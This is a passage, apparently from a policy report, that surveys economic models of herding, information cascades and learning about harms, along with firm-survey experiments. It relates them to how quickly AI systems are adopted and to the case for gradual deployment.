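If nobody invests in the first period, the waiting firms lower their estimate of the chance of success to 59%. They need 60% to break even, so none of them ever invests. Even when the technology would have been profitable, this happens 43% of the time. If one firm invests, the estimate rises to 77% and the others keep waiting. Once the estimate reaches about 97%, further certainty is not worth the delay, and all the remaining firms invest at once.

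A period of very little investment ends in either a surge or a collapse. This is partly good news for gradual deployment, because firms that invest during a surge are seldom wrong that the technology will be profitable. Firms more often make the opposite mistake and abandon a technology that would have been profitable.

The few firms that use a technology during the waiting phase are unlikely to discover a hidden harm, even though this phase looks like cautious early use on a diffusion curve. Suppose a fault injures the customers of one adopter in fifty each year. If five firms use the technology for a year before the surge, there is only about a 10% chance that any of them comes across the fault. If a thousand firms then adopt together, the fault will affect about twenty of them in the following year. The surge comes when firms become confident of making a profit, and they gain that confidence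 by counting how many others have invested, without learning how any of those investments turned out.

The waiting phase may also be short. Chamley and Gale found that when firms can respond to one another very quickly, the game ends very quickly. Nica (2011) explains in the lecture slides *Herding with endogeneous timing of decision* that investment continues only while at least one firm invests in each period, so it lasts for at most as many periods as there are firms. Shortening each period from a year to a week therefore shortens the whole process. Firms that can subscribe to an AI system in an afternoon might spend much less time watching one another than steelmakers deciding whether to build a furnace. In Chamley and Gale's model, herding becomes impossible as the periods get longer, which is an argument for slow procurement.

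### Waiting for the best-informed firm

In *Strategic Delay and the Onset of Investment Cascades*, Zhang (1997) considers firms whose private information differs in quality. Each firm knows how good its own information is but not how good the others' is. Waiting costs money, and the best-informed firm has the least to learn from the rest, so it invests first. The others can tell from its timing that it knows more than they do, and they copy it immediately.

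For a safety team, this is worse than Chamley and Gale's pattern. Nobody uses the technology during the wait, so nobody can discover a fault in it, and then everyone adopts almost at once. The whole industry also relies on one firm's information. If that firm is right 80% of the time, all the firms are wrong together 20% of the time.

Cartwright (2015), in *Strategic delay and information cascades*, found a mistake in Zhang's result. The cascade occurs only if the cost of investing is relatively extreme. At other costs, firms still delay strategically, but they need not all copy the first to invest. Zhang's model therefore shows that a sudden rush can follow a long wait, but not that it usually will.

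The option to wait can also make booms shorter. In Peck and Yang (2009), *Investment Cycles, Strategic Delay, and Self-Reversing Cascades*, the return on investment changes over time and firms receive new information about it. Every cascade in the model eventually corrects itself, and cascades of investment are shorter when firms can delay. This helps if the problem is a fall in profit, because firms respond to profit, but it would not expose a fault that leaves profits unchanged.

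### How easily cascades break

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch argued from the start that cascades are fragile. A cascade may involve thousands of firms, but it reflects the information of only the first few, so a little public evidence can stop it.

In the 70% example, the estimated chance of success after two adoptions is 75%. Suppose someone then publishes a warning that the technology will fail, and such warnings are right only 60% of the time. The estimate drops to 67%. A firm whose own test is also unfavourable now puts the chance at 47% and doesn't adopt, while a firm with a favourable test still does. Firms' decisions therefore depend on their own test results again, and other firms can learn from them.

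Repeated warnings work better than a single one. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch calculated how often firms end up in the correct cascade over a thousand decisions when each firm's information is right 75% of the time. They do so 81% of the time with no public information, 86% with an average of one public release per thousand decisions, and 98% with ten.

They also give a possible example from farming. In a New Mexico village, 84 growers could plant a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as their old seed. None used it in 1945 and 60% did in 1947, but by 1949 only 3% still did, because the villagers had decided it tasted worse. This shows that an industry can abandon a technology quickly when adopters can easily reverse their decision, as farmers can each season. It also shows that fragility doesn't prevent wide adoption before a reversal, since more than half the growers had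 adopted the corn before the village rejected it.

A warning after a surge does little good, because few firms are still deciding. Public results can also be incomplete, because they cover only what somebody has tried. In one model that Bikhchandani and colleagues' survey describes, one option pays either 1 or −1 and another pays either 2 or −2. Everyone sees the result as soon as anyone tries an option. If the first pays 1 and the second looks unpromising, everyone may choose the first forever without finding out that the second pays 2. An industry could settle on a tolerable AI system in the same way, without learning that another would have been better.

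The fragility argument also applies much more to copying than to rivalry. Firms in a cascade are nearly indifferent between adopting and not adopting, so a weak warning can change their decisions. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch point out, however, that when firms conform because others' adoption directly affects their profits, conformity becomes more robust as more of them adopt. The café owner who was losing her lunch trade to neighbours on the delivery app is an example of this.

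### Rivals who share what they know

If cascades arise because firms hide their test results, sharing those results should prevent them. Chari and Kehoe (2002) examined this argument in *On the Robustness of Herds*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. They first let each firm report its private information to the others while keeping the order of decisions fixed. Firms lose nothing by reporting and gain nothing by lying, so they can all tell the truth, in which case no herds form.

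Chari and Kehoe then let firms invest whenever they liked and added a small advantage for moving early, by making the return higher if only a few firms invest. A firm with good news now has a reason to report bad news, to keep its rivals out while it invests. The rivals know this and ignore its reports. If firms base their decisions only on their current estimates, they invest exactly as they would without communication, and the herds return. Chari and Kehoe also found more complicated patterns in which some firms tell the truth at particular times and communication partly works, but only if waiting is costly enough.

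Competitors may therefore doubt a bank's honest warning about an AI system, because a bank that wanted to keep a good system to itself might say the same thing. The model covers only claims about private information that nobody can check. A court judgment, a regulator's incident record or a fault that others can reproduce would be much harder to dismiss. That is a good reason to have an independent body collect reports of faults, instead of relying on rivals to warn one another.

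Chari and Kehoe's work also weakens the argument that firms can avoid herds by adopting a little at a time. They confirmed that herds of investment disappear when firms decide in a fixed order and can choose how much to invest. But herds can return when firms can also choose when to invest, because the loss from delay eventually outweighs the value of more evidence, and firms then invest on limited information.

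### Managers who fail in company

Managers may also copy competitors to protect their careers. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their reputations in the labour market may imitate others' investments and ignore good information of their own. This can be rational for the managers even though it wastes information that would have helped everyone.

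The reason is that owners can't observe a manager's ability and have to judge it from her decisions. Suppose half of all managers are able and half are ordinary. Able managers all see the same evidence about a technology, and it is right 70% of the time. Ordinary managers see random noise, and no manager knows which kind she is. One manager has adopted the technology, and a second has evidence against it. If the owners assume that both act on their own evidence, their estimate of the chance that the second manager is able will be:

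| Second manager's choice | If the technology pays | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts too | 64% | 53% |
| Refuses | 20% | 47% |

Once the first manager has adopted, the second manager protects her reputation better by adopting too, even if the technology fails and refusing would have been right. Able managers see the same evidence, so agreeing with another manager is a sign of ability, and a joint failure looks like bad luck.

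This example depends on able managers' evidence agreeing. Ottaviani and Sørensen, in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that such agreement is unnecessary for herding in nearly all cases, although Scharfstein and Stein had believed it was required. Herding of this kind is therefore possible under a wider range of conditions than the original paper suggested, but this result doesn't show how common it is. The fact that firms act alike doesn't show this either, because they may simply have received similar information, as Devenow and Welch (1996) note of investors.

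Reputational herding is probably harder to break than a cascade. A manager in a cascade who learns of a fault in the technology changes her mind and acts accordingly, but a manager who is protecting her reputation may adopt a technology she already thinks is a mistake. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their survey that pressure to conform tends to stabilise behaviour, while copying others for their information makes it fragile. A public warning would still help if it led owners to blame managers who ignored it.

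The same worry can slow adoption. If a respected manager has turned down an AI system, other managers may do the same even if they think it would work, because adopting it alone and failing would hurt their reputations more than missing out along with their peers. That gives people more time to test the system, though with fewer firms using it.

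## Models of adoption when harm is learned along the way

In the copying models, firms wait to find out whether a technology makes money, whereas gradual deployment is meant to reveal whether it does harm, often to people who neither make nor buy it. In several recent models, information about harm emerges as the technology spreads. These models differ on whether firms left to themselves adopt too fast or too slowly.

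### A disaster that may never come

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe an economy of many sectors that can each switch from an old technology to a new one. The new one improves faster, but it may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, each sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become and tries to switch back, but some sectors can't. Schools that have come to rely on chatbots, for example, may be unable to drop them even once the harm to learning is clear.

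Write μ for the probability that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate of λ a year, so every quiet year is mild evidence that none is. While nothing happens, the probability falls at the rate

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% probability (μ) that there will be a disaster and set its arrival rate (λ) at 5% a year, so that a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to arrive on average. The probability of a disaster falls to 8.4% after 20 years without one, and to 3.3% after 40.

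A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output it would get now exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back after a disaster. That expected loss is the chance of a disaster in the coming year, times the chance that the sector can't switch back, times everything it would lose from then on. The gain grows as the technology improves, and the risk shrinks as years pass without a disaster, so every sector has a best date to switch, and the least harmful sectors switch first. Adoption is therefore gradual and usually speeds up over time. Sectors should wait only because they may be unable to switch back. If every sector could do so the moment a disaster struck, each should switch as soon as the new technology was better.

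To estimate how long adoption should take, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old technology grows at 2% a year, that people discount the future at 4%, that damage runs from one to five times a sector's output, and that half the sectors can't go back to the old technology. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. The published article keeps these assumptions and both figures from the working paper, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), but changes one technical condition so that adoption always speeds up eventually, rather than only if the new technology's growth advantage is large enough.

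Private firms move sooner because they bear only part of the damage. In the article's illustration, a firm's own loss is the square root of the total, so a sector that does damage worth four times its output feels only half of it. The formula then gives these dates, assuming that no disaster happens first:

| New technology grows by | Who decides | First sector switches | Half have switched | All have switched |
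|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | Society | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 |
| 2.6% a year | Firms | Year 18 | Year 27 | Year 31 |
| 3.8% a year | Society | Year 9 | Year 48 | Year 59 |
| 3.8% a year | Firms | Year 9 | Year 33 | Year 40 |

In the model, a faster-improving technology should take longer to spread because its potential damage grows with its capabilities, while a few years' delay gives up little output compared with what is still to come. This result depends on how damage is modeled. If damage instead stays fixed as the technology improves, as Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) also assume in their *Online Appendix*, adoption should be much faster, and faster still for a technology that grows more quickly. The 40 and 60 years are therefore a poor guide to how long AI adoption should take, though the case for some delay is more robust.

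The table also shows that, with growth of 2.6%, the probability of a disaster falls from 20% to 9% over the first 18 years, even though no sector uses the technology in that time. This happens because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed however many sectors have adopted. They defend the assumption by arguing that people can often recognise a technology's misuses before it is widespread. But the model can't support OpenAI's case for learning by release, because nobody in it learns from use.

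### Taxes and sandboxes

A government could slow firms down by taxing the use of the new technology. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the right tax for each sector equals the expected damage that its firm ignores. In the example with slower growth, the tax on the most harmful sector starts at 99% of what the sector would produce with the new technology and drops to 14% by year 43, when that sector should switch. The tax on a sector whose damage is only twice its output starts at 21%. The tax eventually fades to nothing if society learns about the risk faster than the technology grows.

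Setting a separate tax for every sector takes detailed knowledge of the damage each could do. A single tax for all sectors is easier to set, but it can only delay adoption, not change the order in which sectors adopt. That is a problem if the sectors that do the most damage bear the least of it themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation on social media, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. Any uniform tax high enough to hold back the platforms would hold back the harmless sectors for even longer.

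Acemoglu and Lensman propose a "regulatory sandbox" for such cases. Sectors whose potential damage is below a set level may adopt the technology freely, and the rest may not use it until a set date. As long as firms bear less than the full damage, some sandbox of this kind always improves on leaving firms alone, and combining it with a uniform tax is generally better than using either alone. They see a similar logic in the European Union's proposed AI Act, which put stricter rules on high-risk uses.

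The name "sandbox" is slightly misleading, because regulators usually set one up to watch a product being tried out. Here the low-risk sectors go first only because they have less to lose, and the other sectors learn nothing from their experience. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) use the word in its usual sense in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that developers disagree about how risky their systems are and that a regulator can't see what each one believes, so taxes on harm don't produce the best outcome. In their scheme, the regulator first decides whether a system can go straight to the public or needs a trial, and then uses the trial results to release or withdraw it.

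### When only use reveals the harm

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes instead that harm can be discovered only if people use the technology, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. This one change often leads to the opposite advice. In his two-period model, if the technology is harmful and 30% of possible users adopt it in the first period, there is a 30% chance of discovering the harm before the second.

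Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that a harmful technology also does damage of 3, and that the second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. If nobody could learn anything, society should adopt when the probability of harm is below 33%, since the expected damage is then less than the benefit.

Now suppose society can learn from use and abandon the technology if it proves harmful. Full adoption in the first period yields 1 − 3μ on average and reveals whether the technology is harmful. Society then keeps it only if it is harmless, which adds 0.9 × (1 − μ) on average. The total is 1.9 − 3.9μ, which is positive when the probability of harm, μ, is below about 49%. Between 33% and 49%, society should adopt despite expecting a first-period loss, because the value of learning exceeds that loss. Above 49%, it shouldn't adopt at all.

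A formula in the January 2024 draft of the paper would put this limit at 90%, but it has a sign error. At a 90% probability of harm, society would expect to lose 1.7 in the first period and regain only 0.09 in the second.

If adoption can't be undone, society has to be more careful and should adopt fully only if the probability of harm is 21% or less. Above that, it should adopt in part, to learn without committing everyone. The best share to adopt falls to half at a probability of 33% and to about 41% at 37.5%. Above 37.5%, society does better not to adopt at all. The draft puts this last limit at 42%, but at that probability even the best partial adoption does worse on average than none.

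Gans also considers "lab learning", where tests can find the harm without anybody adopting the technology, so nobody needs to adopt it in order to learn. When good tests exist and adoption is irreversible, there is reason to wait for the results, which is Acemoglu and Lensman's conclusion. Gans thinks tests work well for physical products, drugs and buildings, but less well for AI that interacts with human behaviour. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test and still change behaviour for the worse once everyone uses it. Gans's case for wide use is strongest when harm depends on scale in this way.

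For other kinds of harm, the results depend heavily on his assumption that the chance of discovery equals the share of users. Suppose instead that a trial with 5% of users was certain to reveal the harm. At a 40% probability of harm, the trial would be worth 0.53 if adoption was reversible, compared with 0.34 for full adoption. If adoption was irreversible, the trial would still be worth 0.49, while full adoption would lose 0.38. Staged access is better than both a general release and a ban whenever use by a small group would reveal the same harm as use by a large one. Gans seems to have come to a similar view in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), where he expects AI's unintended consequences to be hard to reverse and recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause in development.

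### Adopters who wait for bad news

In Gans's model, a single planner decides for everybody. If adopters decide for themselves, each would like somebody else to try the technology first. Frick and Ishii (2024), in *Innovation adoption by forward-looking social learners*, show how this informational free-riding shapes the diffusion curve. Their adopters are consumers considering something like a new kind of surgery, but the reasoning applies to firms too.

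Each adopter gains 1 if the product is good and loses 1 if it is bad, and nobody can undo adoption. Each new adopter of a bad product has some chance of publicly exposing it as bad, for instance through a serious complication. After one such failure, nobody else adopts. As long as no failure occurs, people grow more confident that the product is good.

Someone who is 80% sure that the product is good and discounts the future at 10% a year gains 0.6 on average by adopting now. Waiting a year reduces that value by about 0.06, but it also gives her a chance to see the product fail before she commits. The two effects balance when a bad product would fail publicly at a rate of 0.3 a year. If more people were adopting, that rate would be higher and she would wait, while if fewer were, she would adopt. The number of adopters therefore settles where people are indifferent between adopting and waiting.

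Suppose each new adopter of a bad product has a one in a hundred chance of exposing it. When people are 80% confident that the product is good, 30 a year adopt. At 90%, people give up more by waiting and face less danger by adopting, so they wait only if more information is arriving, and 80 a year adopt. At 95%, 180 a year adopt. If no harm is found, confidence takes 1.7 years to climb from 80% to 90%, during which 81 people adopt, and less than eight more months to reach 95%, during which another 75 do. This is the steepening part of an S-shaped curve. The curve starts to flatten once so few people are left that their experiences are no longer worth waiting for, and everyone remaining adopts at the next opportunity.

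This is close to what defenders of gradual deployment hope for, but it happens only if people are watching for failures. If they expect news of successes instead, anyone already willing to adopt gains nothing by waiting, since a success would only confirm the decision. Everyone then adopts at the first opportunity, until confidence falls too low to justify adopting. A firm that follows AI vendors' success stories therefore has much less reason to wait than one that follows incident reports. Frick and Ishii acknowledge that many other things also produce S-shaped curves, so the shape alone doesn't show that anyone is waiting to learn.

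Frick and Ishii also found that easier sharing of experiences may not help adopters. If each adopter became ten times as likely to expose a bad product, a tenth as many would adopt each year during the waiting phase, and confidence would rise no faster. Adopters as a group would be no better off, because the gain from avoiding bad products would only offset the loss from getting good ones later. Still, this looks safer. In the example, about 8 people instead of 81 would have adopted by the time confidence reached 90%, so a bad product would have hurt fewer people before anyone exposed it.

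Adoption is slower than would be best for the adopters themselves. If they could agree on a plan, they would start at a lower level of confidence and all adopt as soon as they could. There would be no gradual phase, because evidence in this model comes only from new adopters, so delaying adoption also delays the evidence.

### Evidence from everyone who has already adopted

A hospital that installs an AI system keeps learning about it for years. *Gradual learning from incremental actions* (Laiho, Murto and Salmi, 2025) builds its model around this kind of learning. Every past adopter keeps producing evidence, so the public learns faster when more firms have already adopted, even in a month when no new firm does. Firms differ in how much they would gain, and those that would gain most adopt first.

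In one of their examples, a technology that works is worth 1 to the keenest firm and nothing to the least keen, and any firm that adopts one that fails loses 0.5. When a tenth of firms have adopted, the next in line would gain 0.9 if the technology works and lose 0.5 if it fails. If no more evidence were coming, it would adopt at a 36% chance of success. Because more evidence is coming, it waits until the chance reaches 67%. When half of firms have adopted, evidence arrives faster and the next firm has less to gain, so it waits until the chance reaches 92%. It would adopt at 50% if no more evidence were coming.

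This caution protects firms well. Suppose a few firms already use the technology, everyone puts its chance of success at 30%, and it will in fact fail. The technology would reach half of the firms 43% of the time if they adopted whenever the current odds favoured it, but less than 4% of the time if they waited. This is the strongest support these models give to gradual deployment, and the protection requires no regulator or agreement between firms.

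Even so, Laiho and colleagues conclude that firms adopt more slowly than is best for them as a group. Each firm counts the value of waiting for evidence but ignores the value of the evidence it would produce for others, while a planner would count both. Early on, when many firms still have to decide, the planner would have some adopt even at an expected loss to themselves. Later, it would be more cautious than if there were nothing to learn. Gradual adoption is therefore best in this model, unlike in Frick and Ishii's, because existing users keep producing evidence while new adoption is paused. This assumption is probably the more realistic one for a fault that takes years to appear.

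Free-riding causes the greatest loss when learning could be quick. As the evidence from each adopter becomes more precise, the planner learns the truth almost at once, but firms acting independently still learn slowly because each would rather wait for another firm's adoption to reveal the answer.

### Too slow and too fast

The claim that firms adopt too slowly depends on counting only the effects on adopters. Frick and Ishii, like Laiho and colleagues, count this way, so a bad technology in their models is one that adopters regret. Acemoglu and Lensman count harm to everyone and find that firms adopt too fast. Both errors can occur at once and partly cancel out.

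With Gans's figures, society should adopt a reversible technology up to a 49% probability of harm, partly for the sake of what it learns. A small firm ignores what others learn from it and adopts only if it expects to gain. It adopts up to 33% if it bears all the damage it causes, which is too cautious, and up to 67% if it bears half, which is too bold. Its threshold happens to match society's if it bears about 68% of the damage. A firm that bears less than a third adopts whatever the probability and keeps using the technology even after everybody knows it is harmful, so learning helps only if somebody else can make the firm stop.

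If adoption is irreversible, firms also have a reason to wait for one another. Suppose many small firms each choose between adopting now and deciding in the second period. The shares that adopt now are:

| Probability of harm | Best for society | Firms bear all the damage | Firms bear two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 78% | 56% | 100% |
| 30% | 59% | 19% | 100% |
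| 40% | 0% | 0% | 56% |

Moving a third of the damage onto other people is enough to turn too little adoption into too much, so it matters who pays when an AI system goes wrong. A bank whose system approves bad loans loses its own money and has good reason to let others go first. A company whose system spreads false information may lose nothing. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, found that in many situations, rules that apply after the event, particularly liability, work better than advance restrictions. Going by the table, however, full liability removes the excess but leaves firms adopting too little for others to learn from them, and a government might have to pay some of them to go first.

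Firms that can easily return to their old technology have little reason to wait for others, and society has more reason to let them try the new one. This favours wide early use of AI systems that are easy to withdraw, and caution about the rest. But withdrawing a system is only useful if that also stops the damage. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a sector that switches back suffers no damage at all, which would not be true if a fault had injured people for two years before anyone noticed it.

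If tests can find a harm before release, early use reveals nothing that would justify the risk to users, and the only loss from delay is the benefits people would have had in the meantime. Waiting doesn't help to find harms that only appear in use. Most AI systems probably have faults of both kinds, which is a reason to test first and then release to the smallest group whose use could reveal the remaining faults.

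### The missing competitors

No firm in these models can gain by adopting before a particular rival, so there is no preemption. Acemoglu and Lensman's model has one firm in each sector, and Gans's has a planner with no competitors. In the models of Frick and Ishii and of Laiho and colleagues, adopters are too small to affect one another except through the evidence they produce.

In *Slow Social Learning*, Laiho, Murto and Salmi (2024) let the profit from adopting depend on how many others have adopted, and ask what happens when each adopter's experience becomes more informative. Suppose a technology has a 60% chance of working, and an adopter gains about 1 in each period if it works and loses 1 if it doesn't. If adopters help one another a little, as users of a shared network do, making each adopter's experience 25% more informative lowers the chance of learning early whether the technology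 works from 62% to 59%. More firms wait to learn from others, which makes adopting less profitable for the rest, so still more wait. If adopters instead take a little profit from one another, as firms in the same market do, the same increase raises the chance from 42% to 43%. Each firm that waits now leaves more profit for those that adopt, which limits the free-riding.

That encouraging result about rivalry covers only the profit that adopters take from one another. It assumes that firms that haven't adopted lose nothing when others do, whereas the café owner lost customers to neighbours on the delivery app. In the irreversible example, with a 25% probability of harm, 56% of firms adopt straight away if each bears all the damage it causes. If we add the café owner's problem, so that a firm that waits loses customers worth 0.3 in the first period when all its rivals adopt, and proportionately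 less when fewer do, every firm adopts at once. The share that is best for society is still 78% if customers only move from one firm to another, but no firm is left waiting to learn from the others, and none can go back if the technology proves harmful.

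## Experiments on whether firms and people follow others

In the models, firms hurry to adopt when early adopters are taking their customers, but wait when they can learn from early adopters' mistakes. Market data can't easily show which tendency is stronger, because firms that adopt in the same month may all be responding to the same price cut. Researchers can separate these causes with an experiment. They can't make a random half of an industry install robots, but they can tell a random half of firms how many of their rivals already have them. Both halves face the same prices and technology, so a difference in their plans must come from the news about rivals or from chance.

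### Italian firms and their rivals' robots

*The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment within the Bank of Italy's annual survey of firms with at least 20 employees. About 3,080 firms answered the relevant questions in early 2025. Each reported whether it used robots, predictive AI or generative AI, then guessed what share of firms in its own sector and size class used robotics or AI of any kind. A randomly chosen half of the firms then saw the actual share, calculated from the previous year's answers. Finally, every firm predicted how many competitors would use these technologies by 2027 and stated its own plans.

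Among firms that saw no figure, 93% underestimated the share of competitors using the technologies by at least 2.5 percentage points, and the average guess was 24.6 points too low. Seeing the figure raised the share of competitors that firms expected to be using the technologies by 2027 from 19.3% to 27.4%. It also raised the share of firms planning to use robots by then from 37.6% to 44.3%. If the figure had no effect on robot plans, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about three times in a hundred.

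The 6.7-point gap is the effect of the announcement. To find the effect of what firms expect their competitors to do, Cullen and her colleagues used differences in how much firms learned from the announcement. If the true share is 40%, a firm that guessed 10% learns much more than one that guessed 38%. Among firms whose guesses were equally wrong, chance alone decided which ones saw the figure. For each point by which a firm had guessed too low, seeing the figure raised its forecast of competitors' adoption by 0.339 points and its chance of planning to use robots by 0.242 points. The ratio of the two effects implies that when the share of competitors a firm expects to adopt rises by one percentage point, its own chance of planning to use robots rises by about 0.7 percentage points.

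The same calculation for AI gives almost nothing:

| Technology | Plan to use it by 2027, no figure seen | Plan to use it by 2027, figure seen | Effect of one more point of expected competitor adoption | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics | 37.6% | 44.3% | 0.70 | 0.31 to 1.10 |
| Predictive AI | 48.1% | 50.2% | 0.02 | −0.46 to 0.50 |
| Generative AI | 52.2% | 52.0% | 0.07 | −0.39 to 0.52 |

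The ranges for AI are wide enough to include a fairly strong effect, so the experiment doesn't show that firms ignore their rivals' use of AI. Cullen and colleagues offer two reasons why the effect might be weaker. More firms already planned to use AI, which left fewer to persuade, and rivals were mostly still experimenting with it, which made their example less pressing. The wording of the question may also have mattered, because firms saw a single figure for robotics and AI combined. A metalworking company told that half its rivals use "robotics and/or artificial intelligence" may well think of robots.

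About 95% of the firms could go back and change their first guess after seeing the true figure, and some apparently did. The researchers therefore replaced all the guesses with estimates based on the firms that saw no figure. The 0.7 depends on those estimates, but the simple comparison of 44.3% with 37.6% doesn't use the guesses.

A slope of 0.7 could greatly amplify a small increase in adoption. Suppose a subsidy persuades an extra 1% of firms to buy robots. If all the others noticed and responded at that rate, adoption would rise by a further 0.7 points, then by 0.49, and eventually by about 3.4 points in all. But these firms had noticed very little of what their rivals were doing, and even an official figure only partly convinced them. Each extra point of reported adoption raised their own planned adoption by 0.24 points, and at that rate the subsidy would raise adoption by about 1.3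 points in all. Herding therefore depends on how visible adoption is, and a manufacturer can't see a competitor's software purchases the way a café owner can see delivery riders at her neighbour's door.

Cullen and her colleagues suggest that governments could spread new technology cheaply by publicising adoption rates. That might well work, but it would also remove some of the delay that now exists because firms don't know how many of their rivals have adopted the technology.

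### Keeping up or learning

A firm might follow its rivals because it fears losing business to them, or because it takes their decisions as evidence that the technology is profitable. The difference matters for gradual deployment because a warning more easily stops a firm that is relying on its rivals' judgment than one that is afraid of falling behind.

Cullen and colleagues compared different kinds of market to look for signs of each motive. A monopolist has no rival to fear, so if fear were the main motive, the effect should be weaker where a few firms dominate. They found a slightly stronger effect there, 0.73 versus 0.57 in less concentrated markets. The effect was also stronger among firms with small market shares (0.93) than large ones (0.36). Neither difference is statistically significant. They conclude only that learning must play some part, since firms responded even where competition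 was weak.

Firms don't always see a rival's improvement as a threat. Cullen and her colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Abebe and others on management training in Ethiopia, in which firms did not feel threatened by competition.

Even in the robotics result, the announcement changed the plans of only about one firm in fifteen, on balance. Some firms may have decided to wait and learn from other adopters, but they wouldn't show up in the average if more firms decided to adopt. The survey also asked only about plans for 2027, so it can't show whether firms that follow their rivals would do so within weeks or at some point in the next two years. A fault that takes six months to appear would affect far fewer of them in the second case.

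### AI spending in twelve countries

Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders?*, ran a similar experiment that asked about AI alone. They surveyed 3,316 firms in twelve euro-area countries in late 2025, mostly by telephone. Each firm guessed what share of similar firms had invested in AI, first in its own country and then in Germany, France and Italy, the area's three largest economies. A random half of the firms then heard the actual figures for both. Finally, all the firms said how much of their investment over the next twelve months would go to AI.

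This time, news about rivals did change firms' plans for AI. Firms that heard the figures expected to devote 10.13% of their investment to AI, over a fifth more than the 8.33% expected by firms that did not. A difference this large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

Every firm in the informed half heard both the domestic and the foreign figure, but firms had misjudged the two by different amounts, which let Baumann and colleagues separate their effects. For example, a firm whose estimates were right for Germany, France and Italy but far too low for its own country learned something new only about its domestic rivals. They found that each extra point of expected investment by domestic peers raised a firm's own planned AI share by 0.57 points, while expected investment by foreign peers had no significant effect.

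The euro-area estimate of 0.57 measures how much a firm planned to spend, while the Italian estimates, including the 0.7 for robots, measure only whether a firm planned to use a technology at all, so they are not directly comparable. About 70% of the euro-area firms already used AI at least occasionally. Much of the increase may therefore come from existing users who planned to spend more, which would not move the diffusion curve but would expose more of a firm's work to any fault. The two AI results are compatible because the Italian estimate would not capture a firm that had already decided to use AI and now planned to use it more heavily.

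Some of the figures that the surveyors read out were also less reliable than they sounded. The researchers calculated them separately for each combination of country, sector and firm size, using data from 56 firms on average but from only three in one case. The comparison is still valid because firms were chosen at random to hear the figures, but some firms adjusted their plans to a number that was probably wrong.

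*Innovation without borders?* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, European Central Bank working paper 3246) reports the same study, with the same sample and main estimates, so it is not a second confirmation. In this version, the summary puts the average gap between beliefs and reality above 20 points, but the introduction says that firms underestimated domestic peers by 14 points and foreign ones by 7. These figures could both be right if the larger one ignores the direction of each error, so that high guesses don't cancel out low ones.

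If firms follow only domestic rivals, adoption may bunch within each country but stay spread out across countries, which could give firms in later-adopting countries time to learn from failures elsewhere. By June 2025, 48% of the Austrian firms had invested in AI but only 20% of the Greek ones, so a fault that appeared first in Austria could still warn many firms in Greece. For that to work, firms would have to respond more to foreign failures than they do to foreign adoption. They may ignore foreign peers because they don't compete with them, in which case a report of a foreign failure could still be useful. But if they ignore them because they think conditions abroad are too different to teach them anything, they might dismiss the failure too.

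This study's results fit fear better than learning as the motive for following peers, whereas the Italian study's results fit learning better. The effect of domestic peers was stronger in less concentrated markets and among firms less exposed to foreign competitors, which is consistent with firms trying to keep up with rivals at home. Three researchers worked on both studies and used nearly the same method, so differences in method don't easily explain the disagreement. It is probably best to treat the motive as unsettled.

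### What German firms did a year later

A manager who has just heard that rivals are ahead may announce an ambitious plan and not follow through, or may give the answer she thinks the surveyor wants. Cullen and her colleagues doubt that trying to please the surveyor explains their result, since it should have raised plans for AI as well as for robots. But neither of their experiments has yet shown what firms went on to buy. According to the registration of the Italian study, *An Experiment on AI Adoption*, the researchers will ask some of the firms about their AI use a year later. They were unsure whether they could follow up with firms in the euro-area study, registered as *Innovation Across Borders*.

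Menkhoff (2024), in *Firms' AI Adoption*, registered a plan for a German experiment that would divide about 6,000 firms into three groups in June 2024. One group would receive no information, another would read about studies in which generative AI greatly improved productivity, and the third would learn how many firms in its own industry used AI. Menkhoff (2025), in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, reports that both kinds of information made firms more optimistic about what AI could do for productivity, but no more certain about it. A year later, these changes in belief had made adoption more likely in firms where the survey respondent had a lot of authority over decisions.

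This is the best evidence that such information changes what firms do as well as what they say. It makes sense that the effect depends on authority, because a junior accountant who becomes enthusiastic about AI can't buy it for the company. But the finding concerns beliefs about productivity, which both kinds of information raised, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rivals' adoption. A firm might have adopted AI because it read about the studies.

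Information about competitors did have some effects. German firms that already used AI cut their prices, which looks like a response to tougher competition. Those that didn't yet use it became more optimistic about their business, apparently because they took their rivals' adoption as good news about a technology they could still adopt themselves. This fits learning better than fear. Fear would have made them gloomier, like the café owner in the earlier example if she heard that her neighbours had joined the delivery app.

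Menkhoff's results also show why it is hard to read any of these experiments as a test of herding. Firms that adopt because they learn that AI works may be correcting a mistake. If a firm underestimates its rivals' adoption by 14 or 25 points, telling it the true figure could improve its decision. That should not reassure a safety team, though, because knowing how many firms use a system reveals nothing about faults that none of them has found.

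### Parents who would buy AI and also ban it

None of the experiments with firms included a warning, but Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) gave one to parents in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*. In their main experiment, 993 American parents of children aged 13 to 18 stated how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's schoolwork.

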